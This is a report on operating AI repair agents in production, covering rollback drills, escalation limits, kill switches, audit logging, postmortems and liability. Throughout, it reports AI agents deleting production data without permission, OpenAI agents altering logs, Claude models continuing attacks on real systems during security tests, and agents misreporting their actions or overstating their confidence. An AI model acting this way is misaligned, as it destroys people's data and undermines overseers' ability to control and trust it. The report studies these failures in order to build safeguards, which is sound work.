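Krentsel and colleagues recommend deliberately causing faults to test recovery before a new version reaches its first users. They also want more human attention on changes that are hard to reverse. They don't set out a particular drill, but one that covers the failures above could go as follows:

1. Choose a release that already has several later ones on top of it, and list what a rollback would remove.
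2. Send test orders through the new version, marked so that a program can find them later.
3. Cause a fault and let the agent roll back with its normal permissions.
4. During the rollback, have an engineer change one of the settings that the agent is about to restore. The agent should stop and ask.
5. Compare the code, settings and flags on every server with what they should be, and check that the old version can read the test orders.
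6. Remove the test data and confirm that no live program is still using it.

The last step matters more than it may seem. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 when it tested its disaster recovery over a weekend and accidentally kept using the test data after trading began on Monday.

The team should rehearse restoring a backup on an isolated copy of the system, so that a mistake can't overwrite live data. Afterwards, the team can count the missing records and check whether it could rebuild them from other sources.

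How often to rehearse all this depends on how fast the software changes. At 25 releases a day, there can be 750 releases between monthly drills. It makes sense to rehearse the automatic parts on a staging copy with every release, and to run the full drill on a small part of production once a month. Restoring a backup every three months may be enough, with an extra rehearsal whenever the database structure changes.

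The most useful measure is the share of drills in which correct service returned within the time limit and the comparison in step 5 found no unexplained difference. Speed alone would mislead, because a rollback can finish in two minutes and still lose a day's orders. Twelve successful monthly drills are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 22%. The rehearsals on staging would reach 300 in 12 days. If all 300 succeeded, the failure rate would probably be below 1% for the kinds of fault rehearsed.

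## Stopping the agent and calling an engineer

An agent can keep trying new repairs after undoing a failed one, so a team has to decide in advance when the agent must stop and call an engineer.

### Six triggers and what they miss

| Trigger | When the agent escalates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | The agent rates its chance of success below a set value | Failures the agent feels sure about |
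| Unfamiliar pattern | The incident resembles none in the team's records | A new fault with familiar symptoms |
| Failed check | The alert or users' requests have not recovered after a repair | Harm that nobody measures, such as free orders |
| Repeated attempts | The agent has used up its repairs for this incident | Damage from the first attempt |
| Policy refusal | The gateway rejects an action | Harmful actions that the policy allows |
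| Time limit | The incident is still open after, say, 20 minutes | Fast damage, such as PocketOS's nine-second deletion |

An agent's stated confidence is the easiest trigger to build and probably the weakest. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, and the same models then estimated how likely the finished patches were to work. GPT-5.2 Codex estimated 73% on average, but only 35% of its patches worked. Across all the models and ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher. A rule that called an engineer only for estimates below 70% would have let all of those through.

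Asking models for an estimate while they worked was no better. Their confidence usually fell as they went along, but by about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed. Telling the model to look for bugs before giving its estimate helped somewhat, cutting the share of failures it was confident about from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, though, this only lowered all the estimates by a similar amount, so they were no better at separating good patches from bad ones.

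Training can improve the estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched the final outcome of simulated household tasks. The average gap between stated confidence and actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. The first ability is more useful for escalation because it would let the agent hand an incident it can't fix to an engineer before changing anything.

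Models also differ in when they escalate, according to *Act or Escalate?* (2026). A threshold that suits one model may therefore be wrong for its replacement, so teams should retest it whenever they change models.

A more reliable approach is to escalate whenever evidence is missing, however confident the agent is. *The Abstention Protocol* (Gaikwad and Pandey, 2026) describes CoreSec, which finds the causes of network failures in Microsoft's Azure without a language model. Azure's earlier systems added up weighted warning signs and identified the component with the highest total as the cause. Something in a large network is always slightly broken, so these systems identified a faulty component even when the network was not at fault, and their false positive rate was 18% to 22%.

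CoreSec instead has rules about which evidence it needs. For example, it needs a recent signal from a server's network card before it identifies the cable between that server and a switch as the cause. If required evidence is missing or contradictory, it abstains. Over three years and more than 700,000 incidents, false positives fell below 1%. The rate of missed causes, which includes abstentions, fell from 10% at first to 1.5% in the latest six months. CoreSec only has to choose among five known types of component, while a repair agent faces a much wider range of faults. But a gateway could apply the same idea by blocking a repair until every required check has returned a result. That would have prevented the Azure shutdown that went ahead after three of five safety checks.

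The unfamiliar-pattern trigger depends on the agent having something to compare the incident with. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) points out that experienced engineers recognise faults they have seen before, while current agents start each incident like a newly hired engineer. Some teams now give their agents records of past incidents, which makes familiar faults easier to recognise but doesn't ensure that the agent notices a new one. In SREGym, agents blamed disk read errors on more familiar causes.

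An agent that escalates should give a reason. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, has categories for these reasons, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict and a limit on the agent's authority. If one category becomes common, the team knows whether to add a tool, clarify a policy or change the limit. Podala Narasimha considers a burst of policy refusals a strong sign that somebody has planted instructions for the agent, so security staff should also look into it.

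### Why attempts must be few

A failed repair is evidence about the incident as well as a waste of time. Suppose 80% of incidents are of a familiar kind, and each attempt to repair one succeeds 80% of the time. The other 20% are new, and each attempt succeeds only 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 incidents, the first attempt fails in 160 familiar ones and 180 new ones, so

chance that the incident is new after one failure = 180 / (160 + 180) ≈ 53%

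The second attempt fails in 32 of the familiar incidents and 162 of the new ones:

chance that the incident is new after two failures = 162 / (32 + 162) ≈ 84%

| Failures so far | Incidents still open | Share that are new | Chance that the next attempt works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% | 66% |
| 1 | 340 | 53% | 43% |
| 2 | 194 | 84% | 22% |
| 3 | 152 | 96% | 13% |

A third attempt would fix about 42 of the 194 remaining incidents. In the other 152 or so, the agent would make another useless or harmful change to a live system.

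Whether to try again also depends on how long an engineer would take. If an attempt takes *a* minutes, an engineer would need *E* minutes, and the attempt works with probability *p*, then trying first shortens the expected outage when

*p* × *E* > *a*

If each attempt takes 10 minutes and an engineer takes 40, the second attempt saves an expected 0.43 × 40 ≈ 17 minutes, more than the 10 it takes. The third saves less than 9, so the agent should stop after two. The formula ignores any damage the attempts do, which is a reason to stop earlier. A team can also page the engineer after the first failure and let the agent try again while the engineer is waking up.

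These numbers are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that one failure doesn't change the odds for the next attempt at the same kind of incident. In practice the odds could get worse if the agent keeps trying variations on a wrong idea, or improve if it learns from the failure. A team can replace the percentages with ones from its own records. Stratus's limit of nine retries suits a test cluster but would be far too high for most live services.

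The count should also continue when an alert clears briefly and fires again. If every alert starts a new count, an agent can restart the same program all night without reaching its limit.

### Circuit breakers and the Red Button

A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops an agent or lowers its autonomy after predefined signs of trouble. Podala Narasimha's version for Kubernetes trips after repeated failed repairs of the same object, after repeated policy refusals, or when a change doesn't improve the measurement that triggered the alert. It then hands the incident to a person. Each agent also has limits on how many changes it may make in a given time and how much it may spend.

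In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent keeps restarting a program when the fault is in a database the program depends on, and each restart makes the outage worse. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, because they can happen without an attacker. The breaker would stop this loop after a few restarts.

Many breakers cover only one type of incident. Malik's system, for example, demotes an agent in one category and leaves it working in the others. A team also needs a breaker for the whole fleet of agents. Suppose a company has 40 types of incident, each with a breaker that opens after three failed repairs in a day. A vendor then updates the model, and the agents begin to fail twice a day in every category. No breaker opens, even though 80 repairs fail each day. A fleet breaker that opened after 15 failures in a day would catch the problem early, provided the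 company normally has far fewer.

A severe outage could also open the fleet breaker, because many repairs may fail at once even if the agents are working normally. Stopping them is probably still right, since engineers can investigate more easily when the agents aren't changing the system.

People need a manual stop too. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe Google's "Red Button", a set of emergency controls in the action gateway. Engineers can use it in three ways:

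- They can pause every agent action in progress. This is the fastest way to limit damage, but it may leave a traffic shift half finished, so the engineer has to find out what stopped where.
- They can block new actions. Actions already under way then run to completion.
- They can revoke L3 autonomy across the fleet. Agents can still investigate and propose repairs, but a person has to approve each one.

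The last is the mildest and may often be enough. During a complicated outage, an engineer may want the agents to help read logs without making unexpected changes in production.

Podala Narasimha's kill switch goes further, using one rehearsed action to revoke the agent's identity, shut down its program, cut off its network and end its sessions with the gateway. If all the agent's changes have to pass through the gateway, revoking its identity is enough to prevent new ones, even if its program keeps running. The kill switch can't undo a deletion that the cloud provider has already carried out.

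None of these controls helps if the agent crashes or loses its connection to the model, because it then stops without calling anybody. A separate timer should page the engineer when an alert stays open and the agent has reported no progress.

### Detecting an agent's own mistakes

Circuit breakers usually trip only after several signs of trouble. *AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) proposes a system that checks for harm after every step. Each rule specifies the tool that triggers it, the harm to look for, and the response. For example, whenever the agent runs Python code, one rule checks whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent deletes the copy and checks for others. It then abandons its original task and writes a new rule to block similar plans.

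The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on three kinds of agent: one that wrote and ran code, one in a simulated household, and one that used a web browser. They deliberately gave the agents risky tasks. AIR detected over 90% of the resulting incidents for each kind of agent, including all 143 in the simulated household.

Written remedies worked better than leaving the agent to improvise. The household agent repaired 92% of incidents with them and 81% without, and the browser agent repaired 98% and 77%. The 98% is 43 of the 44 incidents that AIR detected, and excludes three that it missed. The new blocking rules also worked. When the researchers ran the same 100 coding tasks three times, the number of incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0.

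AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. Its checks made safe tasks take 40% to 44% longer.

These results are promising for mistakes that a team can describe beforehand. The researchers based their rules on the risk categories in the test data, but a company doesn't know in advance which mistakes its agent will make. AIR also checks for harm only after a step has finished. The researchers considered the harm impossible to reverse in 18 of the 25 categories of coding incident, so in those categories AIR could only try to prevent it from happening again. AIR might have detected within seconds that PocketOS's database was missing, but it couldn't have restored the database.

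If the agent decides when to call an engineer, it has to judge whether its own actions have gone wrong. Xiao and colleagues suggest passing low-confidence cases to a person, but an overconfident agent can fail to pass on cases it has got wrong. A separate program is a better judge wherever it can measure the harm directly.

### What the engineer needs to know

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday in 2026 because responses from an AI model were stopping partway through. It alerted the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, the coding agent involved in AWS's December 2025 disruption. The team's agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The agent had narrowed the cause to a production bug or a change in capacity, confirmed that customers were affected, and recommended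 a next step. The on-call engineer read the report and decided what to do.

Reads make up 96.9% of the agent's tool calls, and its credentials for the team's AWS accounts are read-only. Every claim in its reports links to the query behind it, so an engineer can check the important ones. If ten agents notice the same failure, a shared record ensures that they open only one ticket with the responsible team.

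For difficult judgements, the agent queries models from three companies and gathers more evidence if their answers differ. Agreement among the models can be weak evidence that they are right. When Kaddour and colleagues had three models predict whether coding attempts would succeed, all three predictions matched in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Somarouthu describes one incident in detail, so the account can't show how often the diagnoses are right. The speed is at least consistent with Anthropic's experience. Claude posts its first analysis of failures in the company's build and test systems a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens.

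The Kiro agent had changed nothing that night, which made its handover simple. An agent that has already tried repairs has more to explain. Its handover might look like this, for an invented incident:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Current state | 4% of checkout requests fail, down from 9% at 02:10 |
| Every change made | 02:21: moved 20% of traffic from cell A to cell B, still in place. 02:29: restarted the payment service in cell A, no effect |
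| Ruled out | Yesterday's deployment, because cell B runs the same version without errors |
| Not checked | The card company's service, which the agent can't inspect |
| Decision needed | Move the remaining traffic, which would bring cell B to 92% of its capacity, or leave it and call the card company |

The list of changes should come from the gateway's records, since agents sometimes report actions they never took. The list of causes the agent ruled out is useful only with the evidence for each. Without it, the engineer either repeats the checks or accepts any mistakes the agent made.

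Published templates cover only part of this. The one in *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026) includes the steps taken and their results, the likely cause with a confidence level, recommended actions and a way to verify the repair, but it has no separate heading for changes already made. CHAP's handover lists the current status, the next action, any obstacles and the policy limits in force.

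CHAP also requires the recipient to accept a handover before it takes effect. This prevents an incident from sitting in a chat channel while everyone assumes somebody else is handling it. Once an engineer has accepted, the agent should lose permission to change the affected service until the engineer restores it.

CHAP also lets an agent ask one question instead of handing over the whole task. If nobody replies in time, the agent uses a default answer. For a change to production, the safe default is usually to do nothing.

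### Who should answer the page first

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond first to every alert and page people only for truly new problems. Tane thinks companies set alert thresholds high because waking an engineer is expensive. If an agent can investigate cheaply, a company can run thousands of checks and catch small problems before they become outages. When the agent finds the cause, it should normally open a pull request that includes its evidence, and an engineer should accept or reject the change.

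Tane is building a company, polylane, on this idea and gives no failure rates. But the post suggests a simple trial. A team gives an agent read access, has it investigate the noisiest alert for two weeks, and counts how often engineers find something the agent missed. This would test diagnosis at little risk. It would provide less evidence about repairs, and a noisy alert may produce few real failures in that time.

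More checks also give an agent more chances to make unnecessary repairs. If an agent with permission to act investigated 1,000 harmless alerts a day and made an unneeded change in 0.5% of those cases, it would make five unneeded changes to production every day. Tane's case is therefore strongest for investigations and reviewed patches.

Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, but worries about complex ones in which an agent tries to help, makes things worse and keeps trying. By the time engineers are called, they have to understand the original failure, the agent's changes and the agent's behavior all at once. They may also have to fight agents that are still making changes. Hochstein cites the behavior of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as a sign that agents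 can act in ways no colleague would.

Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but parts of it have already happened in tests. In *SRE-Marathon*, four methods left users worse off than if no agent had acted when they used one of the two models. Engineers can make an outage worse too, as Knight Capital's staff did in 2012, so an agent's actions have to be compared with what people would have done.

Tane and Hochstein mainly disagree about whether an agent will detect that it can't fix an incident. Tane's plan depends on the agent doing so, and the evidence on confidence suggests that agents often won't. A limit of two attempts, enforced outside the agent, would bring in a person whether or not the agent detects the problem. It would prevent the long series of failed repairs that Hochstein describes, but not the harm from the first two attempts.

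Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, has to repair the Claude service even when Claude is down and can't help. In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie says Claude is extremely good at gathering evidence but can't be trusted to explain it.

On New Year's Eve 2025, errors were increasing on one of Anthropic's models. Claude traced them to a bug that appeared when a request contained exactly 22 images. It then found that about 200 accounts were sending such requests, all from a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way, and concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported an ordinary bug and not called the team that handles account abuse.

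The failure Palcuie describes involves a cache of intermediate results that saves the servers from reprocessing a whole conversation for every new word. When the cache is lost, the servers repeat a lot of work, and the graphs show requests doubling just as errors appear. The lost cache had caused both the extra requests and the errors, but Claude kept concluding that demand had risen and Anthropic needed more servers. Palcuie corrected it six or seven times. A note in Claude's instructions fixed this case, but Palcuie expects Claude to mistake correlation for cause in others.

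An agent with permission to add servers could have acted on that diagnosis. The extra servers might have cleared the alert while the cache stayed broken. According to Palcuie, a new engineer would probably have believed Claude's explanation, so requiring approval might not have helped.

Models have improved since March, and Anthropic's later account of its build and test systems is more favourable. Claude wrote the first situation report in every recent incident that had one. But Claude's most frequent fixes there are pull requests that the on-call engineer reviews, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude doesn't always get the diagnosis right the first time. In addition, mistakes in those systems mainly delay Anthropic's own staff.

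### Whether engineers lose their skill

In the earlier example with a limit of two attempts, about 19 of every 100 incidents reach an engineer, and 16 of those are new. The engineer gets much less practice than before, and almost all of it is on hard cases.

Palcuie worries that an engineer who approves a rollback suggested by Claude may learn little from it, and that junior engineers miss the easy incidents they would have trained on. Engineers woken by a fault also have a strong reason to remove its cause, and they may lose that reason if an agent deals with the fault every night. In the 2026 conference presentation *AI Agents for Incident Response*, Budichenko warns of the same loss of skill among junior and senior engineers but offers no data.

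Krentsel and colleagues cite earlier research that documents over-reliance on automation in general. They conclude that escalation has to preserve people's skill, their awareness of what the system is doing, and their independent judgement.

Google's engineers reply that trying to preserve manual skills artificially is counterproductive when there is too much work to do by hand. Papapanagiotou and colleagues want engineers to design safeguards, check the data used to test agents, and govern what agents may do. This is reasonable for routine work, since few teams would benefit from restarting programs by hand. But AI Operator still escalates to an engineer when it can't find the cause, and that engineer has to be able to take over. Google's best test data also comes from engineers' judgements about real incidents, and those judgements may get worse if engineers handle fewer incidents.

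Neither side has published measurements of what happens to on-call engineers after agents take over. A company could collect its own by timing engineers on rehearsed incidents without the agent's help, before introducing the agent and every six months afterward. The rehearsals would also give engineers some of the practice they had lost. The company could also have engineers handle a random 10% of routine incidents themselves. In the example, that would give junior engineers about eight familiar incidents out of every 100 to learn from, though some repairs would be slower.

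## Recording and investigating a failed change

An engineer who takes over from an agent, or reviews its work later, has to find out what the agent did and why. An investigation can't recover information that nobody saved at the time, so a team has to decide before the first failure what to record.

### What the record must contain

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that lists an agent's call to a database but not the query or the data returned. An auditor would know that the agent used the database, but not what it did there. A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. If the log has no field for approvals, nobody can establish whether the agent restarted a service without permission.

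The record of one change might look like this, for an invented repair:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Agent and incident | repair-agent-07, incident 318 |
| Versions | Exact model version, agent program 4.2, tool catalogue 19 |
| Instructions | Saved copies of the system prompt, the runbook and the alert |
| Data the agent saw | Results of 14 queries, the newest from 02:17:40; the database check timed out |
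| Exact action | 02:18:05: raise the payment service's limit from 100 to 200 requests per second |
| Authority | Rule 12, version 3: no approval needed for increases up to double |
| State before | 6% of requests fail; database at 71% of capacity |
| State after | 02:23:05: 1% of requests fail; database at 94% of capacity |
| Link to the previous entry | Hash of entry 90,441 |

Someone who never saw the incident can learn from this that the repair ended most of the errors but brought the database close to its limit, and that the agent went ahead although its database check had timed out. Rule 12 allowed this because its only test is the size of an increase. The team could now require the database check to finish first.

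The log has to include copies of the instructions, because a link to a runbook opens the current version, which may differ from the one the agent used. The log also has to record refusals. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a modified version. If the log lists only the email that was sent, an auditor can't tell whether the agent got around a rule.

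Each request needs a number that stays the same when the agent retries it. Without one, investigators can't tell one change sent twice from two separate changes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 23 experts, also recommends recording what an agent reads from and writes to its memory. Such a record would have helped with the Azure shutdown, where the agent relied on its memory of a similar case.

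Researchers disagree about how much of the agent's reasoning to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends logging it, including rejected plans. Erman, Francini and Papadis (2026), in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks*, would omit most of it and record more only after warning signs such as repeated retries. Their design saves storage, but they haven't tested it, and a deletion like the one at PocketOS would be over before the extra recording began. However, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that full logs can contain personal data and so attract attackers. A team could keep full logs for a few weeks and then reduce the entries for uneventful repairs to the fields in the table.

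### Why the gateway should write the log

An agent that writes its own log can leave out an action, crash before recording it, or report one that never happened. The action gateway receives the exact request and applies the rule that allows it, so it is better placed to write the log entry. Logging there need not slow repairs much. Nian and colleagues cite a program that intercepts agents' tool calls, checks them against policy and records them, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds.

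The log should be in an account where the agent can't change or delete anything. Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection: none, a log that only accepts additions, a log whose entries are linked by hashes, and a signed log. In a linked log, each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so if an old entry is changed, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the codes, but couldn't forge the signatures in a signed log without the gateway's secret key.

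Papapanagiotou and colleagues call for a complete, unalterable record of every agent's actions, and Malik describes a similar record for Azure's network. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents did alter some logs they could reach, although investigators did not see them change the original records.

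A protected log can still be incomplete. The PocketOS agent sent its command straight to Railway, so a gateway at PocketOS would not have logged it. A team should therefore compare the gateway's log with the cloud provider's. A change that appears only in the provider's log didn't go through the gateway.

### An agent's explanation as evidence

Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reproduces the explanation that Crane got from the PocketOS agent, a fluent list of broken rules and skipped checks. Investigators could test its statements in different ways:

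| Statement in the agent's answer | What could test it |
|---|---|
| Nobody asked it to delete anything | The saved conversation |
| It didn't read Railway's documentation | The log of pages and files it opened |
| Its rules forbade destructive commands | The saved rules |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Reasoning it wrote before the command; repeated runs |
| It wanted to fix the mismatched credentials | Repeated runs without the mismatch |

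The first statement matters because Business Today's own article gives a different account, in which the agent misread a command to clean up unused resources. The third is weaker than it looks. The rule that the agent quotes from its system instructions forbids destructive *git* commands, which act on stored code, and deleting a volume isn't one. Extending the rule to cover the deletion is a sensible reading of its purpose, but the agent's answer doesn't show that the rule played any part in its decision before the deletion.

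A model writes such an answer from the text in its context, which by then includes the rules, the deletion and an angry question. The resulting account can be convincing even if it doesn't match what led to the command.

Researchers test a model's stated reasoning by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning should mention it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which reasoning models mentioned such hints less than 20% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that were biased towards wrong answers and then wrote detailed justifications for them. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that in some tasks the model's answer is determined before the written reasoning begins.

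The reasoning still has some value. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning models are substantially more faithful than other models, and that the result depends on the model and the task. Most of these tests also use exam-style questions, which are very different from a live repair.

Anthropic investigated incidents where Claude models entered real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic first reported that Claude appeared to believe this, because Claude repeatedly called the systems simulated in its reasoning. Anthropic later regretted making strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

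In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly recognised the evidence as real in about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic showed the same evidence piece by piece to fresh copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to be real. The model's answers to follow-up questions also depended on how Anthropic asked. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when told the answer was private. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time.

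Anthropic trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Both are good sources of ideas about why a change failed. But reasoning saved before the action is better evidence than an answer given afterwards, and a log is better than either for establishing what happened.

Asking a second model to explain the failure doesn't solve the problem, because that model may justify the mistake. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran, 2026) reports a small test in which three older models explained the actions of a program that adjusts electricity generation. The models justified the program's wrong actions 80% to 95% of the time. Google has a language model criticise AI Operator's failed repairs and file a bug report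 with a proposed fix. This is safer because the critic can compare the repair with what human experts would have done.

### Blameless postmortems

A postmortem is a written review of an incident that covers what happened, what harm it did, why it happened and what the team will change. In a blameless postmortem, the team assumes that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and looks for the conditions that made the mistake easy. Teams do this mainly because engineers who fear punishment leave things out.

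Avoiding blame in a review still matters when an AI agent made the change, because the engineers who set its permissions, wrote its runbooks or approved its plan may fear for their jobs. If the review ends with "user error", the next engineer may be slower to admit having clicked Approve without reading. "AI error" is no better as a conclusion, because it doesn't tell anyone what to fix.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt a method from aviation and other safety-critical fields that follows a chain of causes. They look for three kinds:

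- System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training and standing instructions. At PocketOS, the safety rules were only text.
- Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the available information, such as a powerful token in a file the agent could open.
- Cognitive errors are the agent's own mistakes in understanding or deciding, such as choosing a deletion to fix a credential problem.

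Unlike an engineer, who usually remembers causing an outage, a model may make the same mistake the next night unless somebody changes its instructions, permissions or tests, so each lesson from the review has to lead to one of those changes. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of postmortems from one live agent system. The system's thousands of tests and hundreds of other checks prevented none of the new kinds of incident but stopped 87% from recurring. The study covers only one system over a short period, but it suggests postmortems are worth the work even if they don't predict the next failure.

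The review also needs to cover what people did and why, but that information is often scattered across chats, notes and typed commands. Google uses AI to assemble these into a timeline. Engineers should check the timeline, since a missing message could make a reasonable decision look careless.

### "User error" and "AI error"

Amazon called the Kiro outage user error, not AI error. The published accounts point to at least four conditions:

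| Condition | What would have happened otherwise | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro chose to delete the environment | It might have tried a smaller repair | Kiro's developers |
| The role allowed the deletion | AWS's systems would have refused it | Whoever managed the role |
| No second person had to approve | A colleague might have stopped it | The engineers and their managers |
| Kiro's own request for authorisation didn't stop it | The engineer might have refused | The engineer, or Kiro's developers if the request was unclear |

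The first two conditions were each necessary. Without Kiro's choice there would have been no request to delete the environment, and without the permission the request would have failed. The person's mistake and the agent's mistake therefore both caused the outage. Nobody can divide the 13 hours between the user and the AI, because removing either condition would have prevented the whole outage. The other two conditions were only probably necessary, since an inattentive approver might have let the deletion through.

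The same reasoning applies to PocketOS. In a post copied on Readwise, Crane writes that the company would never have stored the token had it known the token could delete production volumes. If so, either a clearer warning from Railway or a more careful search of PocketOS's files could have prevented the deletion. The location of the backups made the deletion more harmful but did not cause it.

Knowing that a condition was necessary for the failure isn't enough to decide what to change first. Narrowing a role's permissions takes minutes, and an engineer can test the result. Changing what a model tends to choose is much harder, and the team first needs to know how often the model makes that choice.

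### Running the incident again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't show whether an event caused a failure or merely happened at the same time. Suppose an agent reads an outdated wiki page and then restarts the wrong service. To test whether the page caused the mistake, a team can restore an isolated copy of the system to the moment before the decision, remove the page from what the agent sees, and let it continue. The team then has to repeat the run with the page left in, because the agent might choose differently on a second try even with the same information.

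Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use this comparison to score diagnoses of failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. A model proposes one corrected action, and the original agent continues from there five times. It also continues five times from its original action, and the score is

success rate after the correction − success rate after the original action

If the corrected runs succeed four times in five and the others succeed once in five, the score is 60 percentage points. The best of 13 models averaged 51.3 points on 62 failures, including five that no model could repair. The researchers started with 143 runs but dropped 40 because restarting them changed the outcome too often.

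This variability is the main limit on the method. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models from 2024 and 2025 ten times on each of 19 office tasks. On a scale where 1 means the runs were identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the details passed to those tools scored 0.69. Most of the differences in detail were harmless, such as a reworded search, but in a repair a different detail could mean restarting a different database.

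A failure that doesn't recur may still have come from the agent. If an agent chooses a harmful action 5% of the time, the chance that the action doesn't appear in 20 repeated runs is 0.95^20, or about 36%. Comparisons need even more runs. Suppose the harmful action occurs five times in 100 runs with the wiki page and once in 100 without it. If the page had no effect, the runs with it would still show an excess at least that large about one time in ten by chance.

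Repeated runs also have to start from the same state as the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of a test system whose tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies agreed with each other in all 24 cases, but differed from the original run in 9 cases at a 5% tool failure rate and in 20 at a 20% rate. The differences disappeared when the snapshots also saved the position in the sequence of random numbers. This test did not include a language model. When a model runs on a vendor's servers, exact repetition may be impossible, so investigators have to compare how often each outcome occurs, as *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes.

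In Anthropic's investigation, one model stopped its attack when it realised that the systems were real, but in most repeated runs it carried on. In another test, Anthropic inserted a reminder to Claude Mythos 5 about which systems were in scope. The model stopped at once 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. A repair agent may likewise become less likely to follow a safety instruction as a long incident goes on. Anthropic cautions that its edited transcripts and simulated responses don't perfectly reproduce the original conditions.

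### What the public can find out

The monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has an entry on PocketOS. It consists of an AI-generated summary, an explanation of why the event counts as an incident, labels for the type of harm, and links to press articles. The entry omits the agent's instructions, the token's permissions, the logs and Railway's deletion settings. One of its industry labels is real estate, although PocketOS makes software for car rental.

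The AI Incident Database, another public collection, has similar limits. Its entry *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reproduces a press article that dates the deletion to Friday, 25 April, although the database's own summary correctly gives 24 April. These collections are useful for learning that an incident happened, but a reader couldn't fill in the table of conditions above from either entry.

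Ezell and colleagues explain that public databases usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's reasoning, because they depend on voluntary reports and published information. EU logging rules don't fill this gap because, as Pustozerova and colleagues point out, they don't specify which fields to record for tool calls. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to establish which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards active, and to check whether the developer's planned fixes address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

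A detailed report can expose customers' data or help an attacker, so companies have good reasons not to publish everything. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what belongs in a report from what a company should keep for investigators who ask. Anthropic went further and published the transcript of its most serious incident. For a case like PocketOS, a public entry could list the agent's instructions, the token's permissions and the provider's deletion settings on a single page, without any customer data.

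## Who is responsible when an agent's change fails

Who pays for the damage from a failed change depends mostly on the contracts, whether the harmed customer is a business or a private person, and which country's law applies. An investigation can establish what led to the failure, but it doesn't settle who pays.

Suppose a company runs an online filing service. A nightly program deletes the files of closed accounts, and one night it crashes on a few accounts whose status is missing. The company's repair agent patches the program to treat a missing status as "closed". The patch passes its tests and goes live without anyone reading it. The next night, the program deletes the files and backups of a small building firm that is still a customer. The firm loses five years of contracts, drawings and invoices, and estimates the damage at $400,000.

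### Five possible claims

The building firm will normally claim against the filing company, because that is the only business it has a contract with. The filing company can then try to recover the money from others.

| Claim | Legal basis | Likely defence | Usual effect of the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer against the filing company | Breach of contract; negligence | The company took reasonable care, and the customer should have kept copies | Caps the amount and excludes lost profits |
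| Filing company against the agent's vendor | Breach of contract or warranty; misleading sales claims | The company switched on unattended operation and granted the permissions | Caps the amount and warns that the agent can make mistakes |
| Filing company against the model's developer | Negligence or product liability | The model is general-purpose, and the vendor decided how to use it | Often none, because only the vendor has a contract with the developer |
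| Filing company against the cloud host | Breach of contract | The host carried out a valid command | Makes customers responsible for their own credentials and backups |
| Filing company against its engineer | Breach of duties as an employee | The engineer followed the company's procedure | Matters less than employment law |

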